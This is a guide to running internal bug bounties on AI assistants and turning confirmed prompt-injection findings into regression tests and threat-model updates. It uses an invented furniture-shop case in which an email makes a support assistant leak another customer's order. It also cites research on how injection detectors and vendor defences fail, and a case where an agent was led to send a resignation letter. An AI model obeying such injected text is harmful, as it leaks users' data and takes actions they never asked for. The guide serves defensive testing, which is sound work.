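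The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) draws on a much more detailed scheme, with 247 control objectives across five roles. A company preparing one bounty can fit its list of responsibilities on a page, as long as it follows CoSAI's rule that each component has exactly one accountable party.

| What testers find | Who fixes it | Whom to tell outside the company |
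|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves records that the person asking may not see | The company, in its retrieval permissions | Nobody |
| The system prompt contains a password or a wrong rule | The company | Nobody |
| A tool can do more than the job requires, such as refund any amount | The company | Nobody, unless the framework ignores a limit the company set |
| A supplier's connector ignores the permissions it received | The supplier, while the company restricts or disconnects it | The supplier |
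| The logs don't show which tool the assistant used | The company | The platform vendor, if its service doesn't provide the record |
| The model follows instructions hidden in an email | The model vendor can reduce this, and the company can limit the damage | The model vendor, if it also happens outside the integration |
| Another company's data appears in a reply | The platform vendor | The platform vendor, immediately |

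To decide whether to report an injection to the model vendor, staff can give the same text to the same model version, with invented records and a dummy tool in place of the company's own. If the model still follows the text, the company should send the vendor this stripped-down version, which contains no customer data. The company should limit the damage without waiting for an answer, since the vendor may decide the report doesn't qualify. It should also state in its rules whether the finder may claim any reward the vendor offers.

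The company is still responsible to its customers, no matter who made the faulty part. CoSAI cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares.

The company can't repair flaws in a supplier's connector itself. Microsoft had the same problem with its online services. *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) made any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable impact on those services eligible for a reward, whether the code belongs to Microsoft, another company or an open-source project. Microsoft also promised to do whatever it takes to get such flaws fixed. It argued that attackers don't care who owns the code, and that vulnerabilities often emerge where components meet.

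An assistant consists mostly of such meeting points, so the same rule suits an internal bounty. If a tester shows in a test environment that a supplier's connector exposes customer records, the company can pay the tester and then take the problem to the supplier. Testers must still leave the supplier's live systems alone. Microsoft's own rule would rarely help here, since a customer-built assistant is presumably not a Microsoft online service.

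### Choosing an assistant and its testers

There is little public evidence on internal AI bounties. The best-documented case is a 2024 staff bounty at Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, by Cha, Lugo and Tan, describes this bounty on Agentforce for Developers, an AI tool that helps write code. Employees reported, for example, that the tool might give weight to a customer's gender when it wrote code to predict purchases. Salesforce paid a cash prize for the highest-scoring report but published neither the amount nor the number of reports. Dynatrace, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, has published the prices from a staff bounty called Hack.DT, but it covered conventional software. No public account of a staff bounty on a custom integration seems to give both its cost and its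 results, so a company planning one has to rely on these cases and on public programmes.

A company should begin by listing every assistant or agent it has connected to a model. For each one, it should record the model, the data it can read, the actions it can take, whose login it uses, who owns it, and whether outsiders can get text into its input. An assistant that reads strangers' emails, opens private records and sends messages should come first, because a single prompt injection could make it find private data and send it to an attacker. One assistant is enough for a first bounty. Cha and colleagues advise companies that hire outside testers to narrow the scope to one product suite or a few risks, since testing a smaller area produces more and better results.

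Employees are the easiest testers to start with because, as Dynatrace points out, they don't have to spend time learning the product. They don't have to be engineers, either. Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* describes a separate event in which more than 100 employees attacked one of the company's own models over several weeks. The winners of its prizes for the most interesting attacks included a communications lead and an ethical use policy manager. For a support assistant, the people who answer customers' emails know best what strange things customers write.

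Employees also share the company's assumptions and depend on it for their jobs. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that they may have conflicting incentives and may not be able to refuse a request to take part. Invited researchers avoid some of these problems, but need more preparation and a safe harbour.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends weighing timing, expertise and the sensitivity of intellectual property when choosing between internal and external testing. It adds that an internal team can show early on where an external campaign should focus. For a first bounty, it therefore makes sense to have employees start and a few outside researchers join after a week. By then staff have recorded the obvious flaws, so the researchers can work on harder ones.

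### Building the test copy

Testers shouldn't attack an assistant that is serving real customers. They need a copy with the same model version, system prompt, tools and permissions, but with invented customer records in its database. The permissions matter most, because if engineers give the copy narrower access than the live assistant as a precaution, testers will miss the flaws the bounty is meant to find.

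Each invented record should contain a unique code so staff can tell which record any leaked data came from. Payments and outgoing messages should go to dummy services that log what the assistant tried to do.

The copy should log conversations and tool use automatically. Salesforce had learned from earlier exercises that participants disliked copying prompts into a spreadsheet, so for its xGen event it built a chat window that saved each session's identifier, prompts and responses.

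Staff must also be able to reset the copy between runs. When OpenAI tried to reproduce a large number of suspected flaws in 2026, missing components and differences in configuration at first made it hard to tell whether a flaw was absent or the test had not run properly. A company can check for these problems by sending the copy a few ordinary requests before each batch of attempts.

### Writing the rules

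Piao and colleagues quote bounty policies from companies that use AI in their own products, and these can serve as models for the scope. Tripadvisor's, the earliest to mention AI, excluded the company's AI product altogether. Under later policies, eligibility depends more on a finding's consequences. Priceline, a travel booking site, reviews AI reports case by case and pays if somebody could exploit the issue "in a meaningful way". Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact", and Skyscanner, a travel search site, classes some issues as acceptable behaviour for a language model. Atlassian, which makes software for teams, describes jailbreaking as a multi-turn attempt to get round a model's built-in safeguards.

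An internal bounty covers one assistant with known tools, so its rules can be more specific than those of a public programme, which uses words such as "meaningful" to leave room for judgement about products that change often. For example, the rules can list "a reply to one customer contains another customer's marker" as a qualifying result, which leaves little room for dispute. Since the company is responsible for what its assistant tells customers, it should also consider paying for reports of wrong statements about refunds or prices that the assistant makes repeatedly.

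Dynatrace calculated rewards by multiplying a flaw's CVSS score by a number that rose with its severity level. A flaw with a score of 6.5 earned 50 times that, or $325, and the most severe possible flaw earned $1,000. This formula is quick to apply and easy to explain, but the gender finding at Salesforce could have scored zero under CVSS and earned nothing. Salesforce used a rubric that prioritized bias, safety and privacy. A support assistant needs something in between, with one scale of losses that covers leaked data, mistaken payments and wrong advice.

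Dynatrace also found that employees with a security background were better than others at describing a flaw's worst possible effects, which made rewards less fair. Markers help because a shop worker who makes the assistant leak a record has the same proof as a security engineer who does so.

Staff bounties need conflict-of-interest rules that public ones mostly don't. The people who built the assistant know its weak points, and a reward gives them a reason to leave one in place until the bounty opens. The following rules remove most of the temptation:

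- Nobody earns a reward for a flaw in a part they built, configured or reviewed in the past year, though they should still report it.
- The product team lists the flaws it already knows about before the start, and these earn nothing.
- A new flaw that an employee reports in the three months before the bounty earns the same reward as one found during it.
- Two people decide each reward. Neither may compete, and at least one must come from outside the product team.
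- Taking part is voluntary, happens in working hours and has no bearing on performance reviews.

Salesforce let participants in its xGen event stay anonymous, and most of the unconventional attacks came from anonymous participants. A paid bounty requires names for payroll, but one person outside the product team can hold them until the rewards are settled.

### The fixed period and the work behind it

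A fixed period suits employees who have other jobs to do, and it lets the company freeze the test copy. If somebody changes the model or the system prompt partway through, triagers can't compare reports from before and after the change. Two weeks is long enough for people to return to an idea after their first attempts fail.

The organisers will be busy for longer. Pascal Schulz ran a staff bounty at a publicly traded software company and describes it in Hammond's *Here's how running an internal bug bounty program can boost your company's security posture* (2022). It took him three months, plus time from colleagues, and most of that time went on screening reports. Intigriti's *Considerations for running an internal bug bounty program* adds that several employees often find the same easy flaw and describe it differently, which makes duplicates hard to spot. Intigriti is a bounty platform that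 sells triage and employs Schulz, so both have an interest in making the work sound heavy. Dynatrace, which sells no such service, also found that triage took a lot of time. It received nearly twice as many findings as it expected and had to double its reward budget.

A company also has to keep engineers free for the repairs. OpenAI went furthest in 2026, when it assigned 25% of its product engineers to finding and fixing vulnerabilities, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* says these engineers set aside some time for the work, so it may have been part-time. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* doesn't mention the 25%, but says the security sprint involved more than 250 people and covered over 100 service areas.

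During the sprint, OpenAI used its own models to find, check and fix flaws. The sprint was not a bounty, and OpenAI mentions no rewards in its account. Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, while others were still listing the systems. OpenAI identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% by running the software. It also found that some patches merged into the code had not yet reached every running system.

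A team of eight engineers could apply the same proportion by keeping two free during the bounty and for a week or two afterwards. OpenAI's rates also suggest that the company should expect far more reports than distinct flaws, although people and AI agents may differ in how often they report the same flaw. The company should pay as soon as triage confirms a report, since employees can't speed up the repair and shouldn't have to wait for it.

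### An invented example: a shop's support assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop has built a customer-support assistant on a vendor's model. The assistant reads emails sent to the support address, looks up orders, replies to customers and issues refunds of up to $100 without approval. Its system prompt tells it to discuss an order only with the customer who placed it, but the lookup tool opens any order whose number the assistant supplies.

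The shop builds a test copy with 40 fake customers and 200 fake orders and puts a unique marker in each order's delivery notes. Refunds go to a dummy payment service, and emails can reach only the testers' mailboxes. Each tester controls two of the fake customers.

Twelve employees from the support, warehouse and engineering teams test for two weeks, spending about eight hours each. Four invited researchers join for the second week, for a fee of $500 each plus any rewards. Rewards are $100 for a low-severity flaw, $500 for medium, $1,000 for high and $3,000 for critical. The bounty covers leaks of another customer's data, refunds that aren't owed, messages to the wrong person and repeated false statements about refund terms.

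The testers send in 48 reports:

| Result of triage | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Distinct valid flaws | 11 |
| Duplicates | 17 |
| Out of scope, mostly rude or off-topic replies | 13 |
| Not reproduced | 7 |
| **Total** | **48** |

One of the 11 flaws is critical, one is high, four are medium and five are low, so the rewards come to $6,500.

On the fourth day, an employee who handles returns reports the critical flaw. She has sent an email as one fake customer, containing text that the assistant treats as an instruction from the shop. The assistant looks up a second customer's order and sends the first customer a reply containing the second customer's name, address and purchases, along with the marker from the second customer's order.

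Two triagers send the same email 20 times and reset the test copy before each run. The assistant discloses the order in 16 runs and ignores the text in the other four. When they replace the text with a plain request for the same order, the assistant refuses all 20 times. The system prompt therefore stops a customer who simply asks for the order, but it usually fails to stop the text in the email.

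The triagers rate the flaw critical because the second customer did nothing to cause the leak. The shop also numbers its orders in sequence, so an attacker could work through them one email at a time. The report goes to the shop's product team, which owns the lookup tool. The model follows the same text in a bare test with invented records, so the shop sends that version to the model vendor too. The shop pays the employee $3,000.

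An invited researcher earns the reward for the high-severity flaw by sending two emails a few seconds apart and getting two refunds for one order. The flaw is an ordinary software bug in the refund tool, and a web form connected to the same tool could also have triggered it.

The shop values an hour of staff time at $75, and had planned for 40 reports at an hour and a half each:

| Item | Budget | Spent |
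|---|---:|---:|
| Rewards | $10,000 | $6,500 |
| Researchers' fees | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Building the test copy, 60 hours | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Organising, 40 hours | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Employees' testing, 96 hours | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Triage, 60 hours planned and 72 worked | $4,500 | $5,400 |
| **Total** | **$31,200** | **$28,600** |

The bounty therefore costs $2,600 for each distinct flaw, before any repairs.

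### Bounty or penetration test

A staff bounty costs money even if nobody finds anything, so the reason people often give for recommending bounties, that the company pays only for results, mostly doesn't apply. In the example, rewards make up less than a quarter of the cost, and the shop would have spent most of the rest without a single finding.

There is little public data for comparing the cost of a bounty with that of a penetration test. Dynatrace calls external tests expensive but gives no figures. Piao and colleagues cite research that found bounties often cheaper than a company's internal spending on software security, but that research doesn't cover penetration tests or staff bounties on AI products. A company can get a quote and make the comparison itself. The furniture shop needs the test copy either way, so it should compare the quote with the remaining $24,100. If the quote is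 lower, the bounty is worth the extra money only if it finds things the professionals would miss or if employees learn enough from taking part.

Penetration tests and bounties differ more predictably in coverage than in price. Penetration testers can work through an agreed list and report what they tried, including where they found nothing. A tester who read the design of the shop's lookup tool might notice within an hour that it opens any order. Bounty participants choose their own targets, so they may all skip the same part. At Salesforce, the staff reports didn't cover some kinds of risk well enough, so the responsible AI team wrote its own adversarial prompts for those. Salesforce reported 90% fewer problematic outputs from adversarial prompts, but this followed further rounds of testing and new safeguards, so the drop can't be credited to the bounty alone.

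Salesforce also hired an outside firm to attack the same product, because internal and external testers each miss things. Cha and colleagues recommend choosing a firm that has done adversarial testing in the company's field, showing it examples of good and bad prompts, and reviewing samples of its work along the way. This matters for an assistant because a firm that tests only the website and the surrounding network could miss an injection that arrives by email.

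A company with nobody free to triage reports should buy the penetration test. A company that can spare the staff will probably learn more by running the bounty before the test, because the logs of the test copy show which tools the participants rarely used. If only two of the shop's 16 testers tried to obtain a refund, the outside firm should start with refunds.

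## Turning a confirmed finding into a regression test

If a company edits its assistant's system prompt or moves to a new model, an attack it had stopped may start working again, and nobody will notice until somebody tries it. A regression test is a repeatable test that shows whether a fixed flaw has come back. The company keeps these tests in a library and runs them whenever the model, a prompt or a tool changes.

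Software teams have long written regression tests for ordinary bugs, and one run is usually enough to show whether the bug has returned. A test for an AI flaw needs repeated runs and has to cover wordings the researcher never tried.

### Building the test

The table applies the procedure to the critical flaw in the invented furniture shop, where an employee's email made the support assistant send her another customer's order.

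| Step | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Reduce the report | Cuts the email down to the text that the assistant mistakes for an instruction from the shop |
| Record the versions | Saves the model version, system prompt, lookup tool, permissions and settings |
| Replace real data | Uses two fake customers and puts a new marker in each field of the second customer's order |
| Define failure | Counts a run as failed if the reply to the first customer contains any of the second customer's markers |
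| Write variants | Writes 20 emails that exploit the same weakness in different words |
| Hide some variants | Shows the engineers 12 and keeps eight back |
| Run before and after the fix | Runs each variant 20 times on the old version and 20 times on the new one |
| Keep running the test | Repeats it after every change to the model, prompt or tools, and once a week |

To reduce a report, staff remove one element at a time and check whether the attack still works. The employee's email might include a complaint about a late sofa that makes no difference. With 20 runs per version, staff can trust only large changes in the success rate. The original email worked 16 times, and a shortened one that works 13 times could be just as effective. Staff should also look for conditions outside the text that the attack depends on. This attack needs a lookup tool that opens any order, which points to the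 best fix.

The record should give the exact model version. Vendors often offer a general model name that always points to the newest version, and a record with only that name won't show whether the model has changed since the last test.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes injection tests for which Google DeepMind generated thousands of conversations, each containing a different fictional passport number, social security number or password reset token. The attack text couldn't contain these values in advance, so any value that reached the attacker must have come from the conversation.

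Markers should be short and contain no spaces. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found that searching for the exact injected text was unreliable in AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents, because the software breaks long text across lines. The shop also needs a marker in every field, because a reply that gives the second customer's address but omits the delivery notes is still a leak.

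Failure is best defined as an observable event, so that nobody has to interpret the assistant's words. Shi and colleagues counted an attack on Gemini's email tool as successful only if the model called the sending function with both the attacker's address and the private data; text that only looked like such a call did not count.

Some flaws leave no such trace, like the false statements about refund terms that the shop's bounty also covered. Either a person or a language model with a written list of what a correct answer contains has to judge whether a reply is false. Staff should first try a model grader on replies that people have already rated, including some that are correct but oddly phrased.

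Staff also need to check that the test works. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), a study of AI agents that develop software, recommends trying the pass/fail check on a secure reference version. The shop can create one by disconnecting the lookup tool, and every run should then pass. It should also run the test on the vulnerable version, where the original email should cause about 80% of runs to fail. The study adds that automated checks must detect runs that produce nothing. An assistant that crashes leaks no orders, so the shop should repeat such a run instead of counting it as a pass.

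A variant should exploit the same underlying flaw with different wording. For the shop, the instruction could be in another language or in an attachment, or it could ask for an order by the customer's name. A language model can write many variants quickly, but staff should keep only those that work at least sometimes on the vulnerable version, because the others can't show that the fix helped.

The shop hides some variants from its engineers because engineers who can see every variant may end up blocking those texts and little else. Liu's results show that holding back a random share isn't enough. PIGuard, a published detector of prompt injections, was trained on attacks from one half of a benchmark called BIPIA. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, it caught 95.1% of attacks from the other half but only 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo. The two halves of BIPIA came from the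 same generator and appeared in the same kinds of emails, tables and code, so the unseen attacks were much like the ones used in training. Someone who didn't write the visible variants should therefore write the hidden ones, and a few of those should reach the assistant by another route, such as the notes on an order.

Comparing results before and after a fix shows the fix's effect only if nothing else changed in between. The comparison should include ordinary requests, such as customers asking about their own deliveries, because an assistant that refuses everybody would pass every leak test. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, including one that said only that a password had been updated. Since one flagged output is enough to stop a task, this would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

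*When Talk Isn't Code* recommends making adversarial tests part of continuous integration, the automatic checks that run whenever somebody changes the software. In its experiments, programs passed their public tests and were still open to attack. The shop's weekly run covers changes made by others, such as an update to the model vendor's filters.

### What the test should show after each fix

The shop can try to stop the leak in several ways, and the test should give different results for each.

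| Fix | In the shop | What the test should show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | The lookup tool opens only the sender's own orders | The tool refuses every time, even when the model asks for the wrong order |
| Add a confirmation step | An employee approves each reply that contains order details | Nothing leaves before approval, and the employee sees the real recipient and the full text |
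| Classify the input | A classifier checks incoming emails | It catches visible and hidden variants at similar rates and lets ordinary emails through |
| Classify the output | A classifier checks replies for other customers' data | No part of a blocked reply reaches the sender |
| Retrain the model | The vendor trains it to ignore instructions in emails | The model attempts fewer wrong lookups and handles ordinary requests as well as before |

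Changing a setting is much faster than retraining a model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google therefore responds to immediate threats with controls it can change through a central configuration: confirmation requests, link filtering and rules on combining tools. A company can run the same attacks against the quick fix first and against the retrained model months later.

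OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the company's agents are designed to ask for confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase. A regression test can easily check that the request appears, but it can't show that a hurried user will read it.

An input classifier can miss a whole class of attack, so variants should differ in the task requested as well as the wording. Liu tested injections that instructed a model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of them, but it had been trained on the same benchmark. The next best detector caught 39%.

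When several fixes work together, a test can pass even though one of them has failed. After the shop restricts its lookup tool, no order will leak through it even if a new model obeys every hidden instruction. The shop should therefore count how often the model attempts a forbidden lookup. If that number jumps, the assistant's other tools, such as refunds, may be at risk.

Shi and colleagues measured two fixes separately and together, using an automated attack on Gemini's calendar tool. The attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. It succeeded 10.8% of the time against the older Gemini 2.0 with a warning placed after the retrieved text, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the same warning. The warning was far more effective than the training in this test. But it included an instruction not to reveal private information, which could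 also stop the model from sharing what the user wants shared.

### How many failures to allow

Even a test that never fails leaves some doubt about the true failure rate, p. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of n clean runs in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

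After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to lower that upper bound to 0.1%.

Requiring zero failures causes the opposite problem as the library grows. Suppose the shop has 200 tests, counting each variant separately, and runs each one 10 times. If every test has a true failure rate of 0.5%, which the shop considers acceptable, the chance that all 2,000 runs pass is 0.995^2000, or about 0.004%. The rule would therefore block almost every release, and engineers would soon learn to ignore it.

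The shop could instead allow one failure per test. The chance that a given test fails two or more of its 10 runs is:

1 − 0.995^10 − 10 × 0.005 × 0.995^9 ≈ 0.0011

If an acceptable release has a 0.0011 chance of failing each of 200 independent tests, a rule that blocks a release after any failure will block about 20% of acceptable releases, since 1 − (1 − 0.0011)^200 ≈ 0.20.

Allowing one failure also misses more real problems. If the shop's flaw returned at a rate of 10%, a single test under that rule would catch it only about a quarter of the time. Staff get better results by running any test with at least one failure another 50 times and blocking the release if three or more of the new runs fail.

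| Rule | Acceptable releases blocked | Chance that one test catches a flaw that returns at 10% | Chance at 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No failures in 10 runs | Over 99.9% | 65% | 89% |
| One failure allowed in 10 runs | 20% | 26% | 62% |
| Any failure leads to 50 more runs, and three failures in those block the release | 2% | 58% | 89% |

The second round adds about 490 runs on average to the first 2,000. All three rules would almost certainly catch the flaw if it returned at its original rate of 80%. The figures assume that staff reset the test copy before each run.

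### When a low failure rate is still too high

Even a 1% failure rate would be unacceptable for the leak of customers' orders. An attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of getting at least one order, and an attacker who sent 5,000 could expect to get about 50. At a 0.1% failure rate, 5,000 emails would still expose about five customers' orders.

A severe action therefore needs a hard control, a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model writes. The shop's lookup tool can compare the order's owner with the customer whose email the assistant is answering, and refuse the lookup if they differ. It must get the customer's identity from a login or a verified email address, because a hijacked model could supply a false identity. *GitInject* (2026), a study of injection attacks on AI tools in software development, also argues for controls in the surrounding system, which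 are harder to bypass by injection because they work independently of the model.

A hard control also makes the test simpler. Staff call the lookup tool with the wrong customer's order number, without involving the model. The tool should refuse every time, so a single failure blocks the release.

Some harms have no such control. Software can check who owns an order, but it can't reliably check whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody make a weapon. Agents with broad access are also hard to restrict. OpenAI's browser agent can take many of the actions its user can, and the company says the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees challenging. In such cases, a company has to combine imperfect defences and reduce what the system can reach.

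### Whether defences generalise from a few attacks

A vendor that trains a filter on known attacks hopes that it will also stop new ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that this can work. The researchers started with as few as one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. They had a language model generate 1,000 imitations per strategy, then used these to train a filter that checked users' input.

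Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. It blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. On average, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without the imitations and about 1.3% with the full set. Filters based on text patterns also did well against familiar attacks, but noticeably worse when the attacks changed.

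Peng and colleagues had chosen the unseen variants in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the updated filter. They acknowledged that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it. They also warned that fast updates alone may be inadequate if a single harmful output can do substantial damage. The method depends on hearing about new jailbreaks early, and they suggested using bug bounties to do that.

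*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a filter that learned to block ten jailbreak attacks, one after another. With full training, it blocked every test example of each attack. But each result came from the update for that attack, so the results don't show whether the filter still blocked the first attack after the tenth update. A company that retrains a filter should rerun its whole library of tests, not only the newest one.

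Google DeepMind's experience shows that old attacks can be misleading. Shi and colleagues generated many successful injections and trained Gemini 2.5 to carry on with the user's request instead. They then tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The prompts involved five tools that were not used in training, so Gemini 2.5 had learned something more general than how to protect particular tools.

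When automated attackers could adapt to Gemini 2.5, though, the best of them succeeded 53.6% of the time through the email tool, compared with 99.8% for Gemini 2.0, and 94.6% through the calendar tool, compared with 100%. Google had used the email tool in training but not the calendar tool. The success rates of other attacks fell further, and one that relied on strings of random text went from 98.6% to zero through the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues concluded that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested only the old attacks.

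Another approach is to keep training a filter against an automated attacker that also keeps improving. In *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a filter trained this way caught 95.0% of unsafe inputs on average across nine safety benchmarks, more than any other filter tested. The filters also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the changing attacks contributed.

Liu's work suggests that the text surrounding an attack matters as much as the attack's own words. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack texts in the InjecAgent collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one it hadn't seen. The difference means little because only nine attacks were unseen, but training on an attack clearly gave PIGuard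 no large advantage in catching it.

A detector from Horizon-Labs did much better on agents, catching 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections. Horizon-Labs had trained the detector on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found none of AgentDojo's attack templates in the training datasets he checked. A company that wants to train a filter on its bounty findings should therefore save the whole email or record that carried each attack, and test the filter on its own assistant's tool outputs.

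### From bounty reports into vendors' safeguards

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) is the clearest published account of this process. It says that bounty researchers helped Google build a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities and hostile inputs. Google used the catalogue to build classifiers that check emails and files for malicious instructions before Gemini answers questions about them.

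Gavish described the next stages ten months later. Google's staff reproduce each new finding, check whether it is a duplicate, sort it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. Besides bounty reports, the catalogue includes findings from human and automated red teams and from public disclosures. A tool called Simula generates variants, which Google divides into training and validation sets. Google then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications, with and without the defence it is measuring. Neither post says how many bounty findings are in the catalogue or gives success rates before and after a fix, so outsiders can't tell how much the bounty contributed.

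There is less public evidence from other vendors. Anthropic's bounty rules let it use all submissions for safety research and model development, but this doesn't show that any particular jailbreak became a test. OpenAI has a programme called Defense Factory, in which its engineers use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's security bounty complements this work.

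OpenAI gives more detail about attacks it found itself. It trained an AI attacker to look for prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. One injection made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in external reports, which is a good reason not to rely on a bounty alone for tests.

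### Tools for running the tests

Open-source tools can automate some of the repetitive work. Nvidia's garak sends a model large sets of known attacks and checks the replies with automatic detectors. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building such tests, with components that rewrite an attack, continue it over several messages and score the result. A company can start with garak's ready-made attacks and use PyRIT to turn its own findings into tests. Neither tool comes with the furniture shop's orders, refund limits or markers, so staff still have to connect the tool to the test copy and define what counts as a failure.

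Researchers have also built tools that search for new injections against agents. *VeriGrey* (2026) records the sequence of tools an agent uses, generates altered versions of an injection and saves the successful ones so that staff can reproduce them. *PI-Hunter* (2026) looks for outside sources through which an injection can enter an agent and searches again after a patch, but it doesn't propose fixes. Both could help a company find variants of a confirmed flaw, though a simple script is enough to run the first dozen tests.

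### Overfitting, stale tests and leaks

Hidden variants gradually lose their value. Every time engineers learn that a fix failed on one, they get a hint about what it contains, and after enough attempts they may have fitted the fix to the hidden set as well. The organization can slow this down by telling engineers only the total number of failures. It should also replace a few hidden variants after each major fix and move the old ones to the visible set.

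The library as a whole also becomes less useful over time, because attackers learn from their failures while the stored attacks stay the same. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes this imbalance for jailbreak defences. In its experiments, two attacks that adapted after each failed attempt defeated both of the fixed defences they were tested against. Passing every test in the library may therefore show only that the company has stopped the old attacks. Another bounty round, or an automated attacker working on the current version, can supply new ones.

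Changes to the product can stop a test from working without anyone noticing. If the shop renames its lookup tool, a test that counts calls to the old name will pass every time. Staff can check for this by occasionally running the library on a copy of the assistant with the restriction on lookups switched off. Any test that still passes on that copy needs repair, unless it covers a different flaw. Staff should also remove tests for features that no longer exist.

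A test library is also a collection of attacks that once worked on the company's product, so a leak would give attackers starting points. The company should store the library separately from its ordinary code and let only the people who run the tests read the hidden variants.

A leak can also spoil the tests. If the texts end up in a model's training data, the model may learn to resist those exact attacks and pass without becoming safer against others. This can happen without a break-in, because the shop sends its hidden variants to the model vendor every time it runs the test. The shop should check whether its contract allows the vendor to train on them.

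## Updating the threat model from findings

A regression test shows whether a known flaw has come back. The flaw may also be a sign that the company misjudged how somebody could attack its product. The company should correct that mistake in its threat model, a written account of what a system must protect, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it.

### What a threat model lists

A threat model for an AI product starts with its assets, the things the company or its users could lose. For users of Google's Gemini assistant, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) lists personal data, the applications and household devices Gemini can control, and the user's location and state of mind. State of mind belongs on the list because a hijacked assistant can read abuse aloud.

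The threat model also lists attackers, their goals and their capabilities. The attackers Nassi and colleagues describe include a burglar who wants a window open, a spouse or boss who wants to know where the user is, and a fan who wants to film a celebrity. These attackers need the victim's email address but no expertise in AI. Such details help the company choose defences. For example, Google Calendar users can keep invitations from unknown senders off their calendars, but this won't stop a spouse, who is a known sender.

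An AI product also needs a list of every source of untrusted text, meaning anything the model reads that an outsider could have written. Emails and web pages are obvious, but file names, form fields and calendar titles are easier to forget. The company should also list the assistant's tools, because they determine what an attacker can do by hijacking the model.

Finally, the threat model marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes from one level of trust to another. Ordinary software can store the text a customer enters in a web form without running it as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the customer's text in the same input, so it can treat the text as instructions. Every point where outside text enters that input is therefore a trust boundary, and so is every point where the model's output triggers a tool.

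### The review after a confirmed finding

After each confirmed finding, the people responsible for the product should answer five questions:

1. Did the threat model list this route?
2. Which assumption failed?
3. Where else does the product rely on the same assumption?
4. Which control would close the whole class of attacks?
5. Which tests, and which parts of the bounty's scope, should change?

In the invented furniture shop, an employee's email made the support assistant send her another customer's order. The shop's threat model had included customers asking for someone else's order, which the system prompt stopped, but not emails posing as instructions from the shop.

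The shop wrongly assumed that customer email is data and never instructions. It should record that false assumption explicitly, because if it records only that the system prompt was too weak, the engineers will probably write a longer one.

The same assumption holds in at least two other places. Customers type delivery notes at checkout, and the assistant reads these notes when it opens an order. An attacker could plant an instruction there and later send a harmless-looking email about the order. The assistant also reads the courier's status messages to tell customers where their furniture is. A dishonest driver, or someone who has broken into the courier's system, could put an instruction in one of those messages. The assistant would then be talking to the victim, and could give them a fraudster's phone number to call about a redelivery fee.

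### A filter or a narrower lookup

The shop could try to stop these attacks with a filter that checks incoming emails for instructions. Suppose the filter catches 95% of them. The original email worked in 80% of runs, so an attempt would now succeed about 4% of the time. If an attacker sends 100 differently worded emails, each with an independent 4% chance, the probability of getting at least one order is:

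1 − 0.96^100 ≈ 98%

The filter also wouldn't cover the delivery notes or the courier's messages unless the shop checked those too, and the shop would have to do the same for every new source of text.

The alternative is the hard control on the lookup tool, which ties each lookup to the verified sender. It stops both the email and the delivery-note attack from exposing another customer's order, however the attacker words them. It also fits the advice of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP recommends designing the system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get a model to follow their instructions, and limiting what the model can do and where its output can go.

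The narrower lookup won't work for some customers, such as those who write from a different address than the one they ordered with or ask about a spouse's order. If these customers send 5% of the shop's 1,000 weekly emails, employees will have to handle 50 more emails a week or send those customers to a login page. Anyone can type a false sender address, so the shop's mail server must check that each message came from the domain it names. An attacker who has taken over a customer's mailbox will still pass that check.

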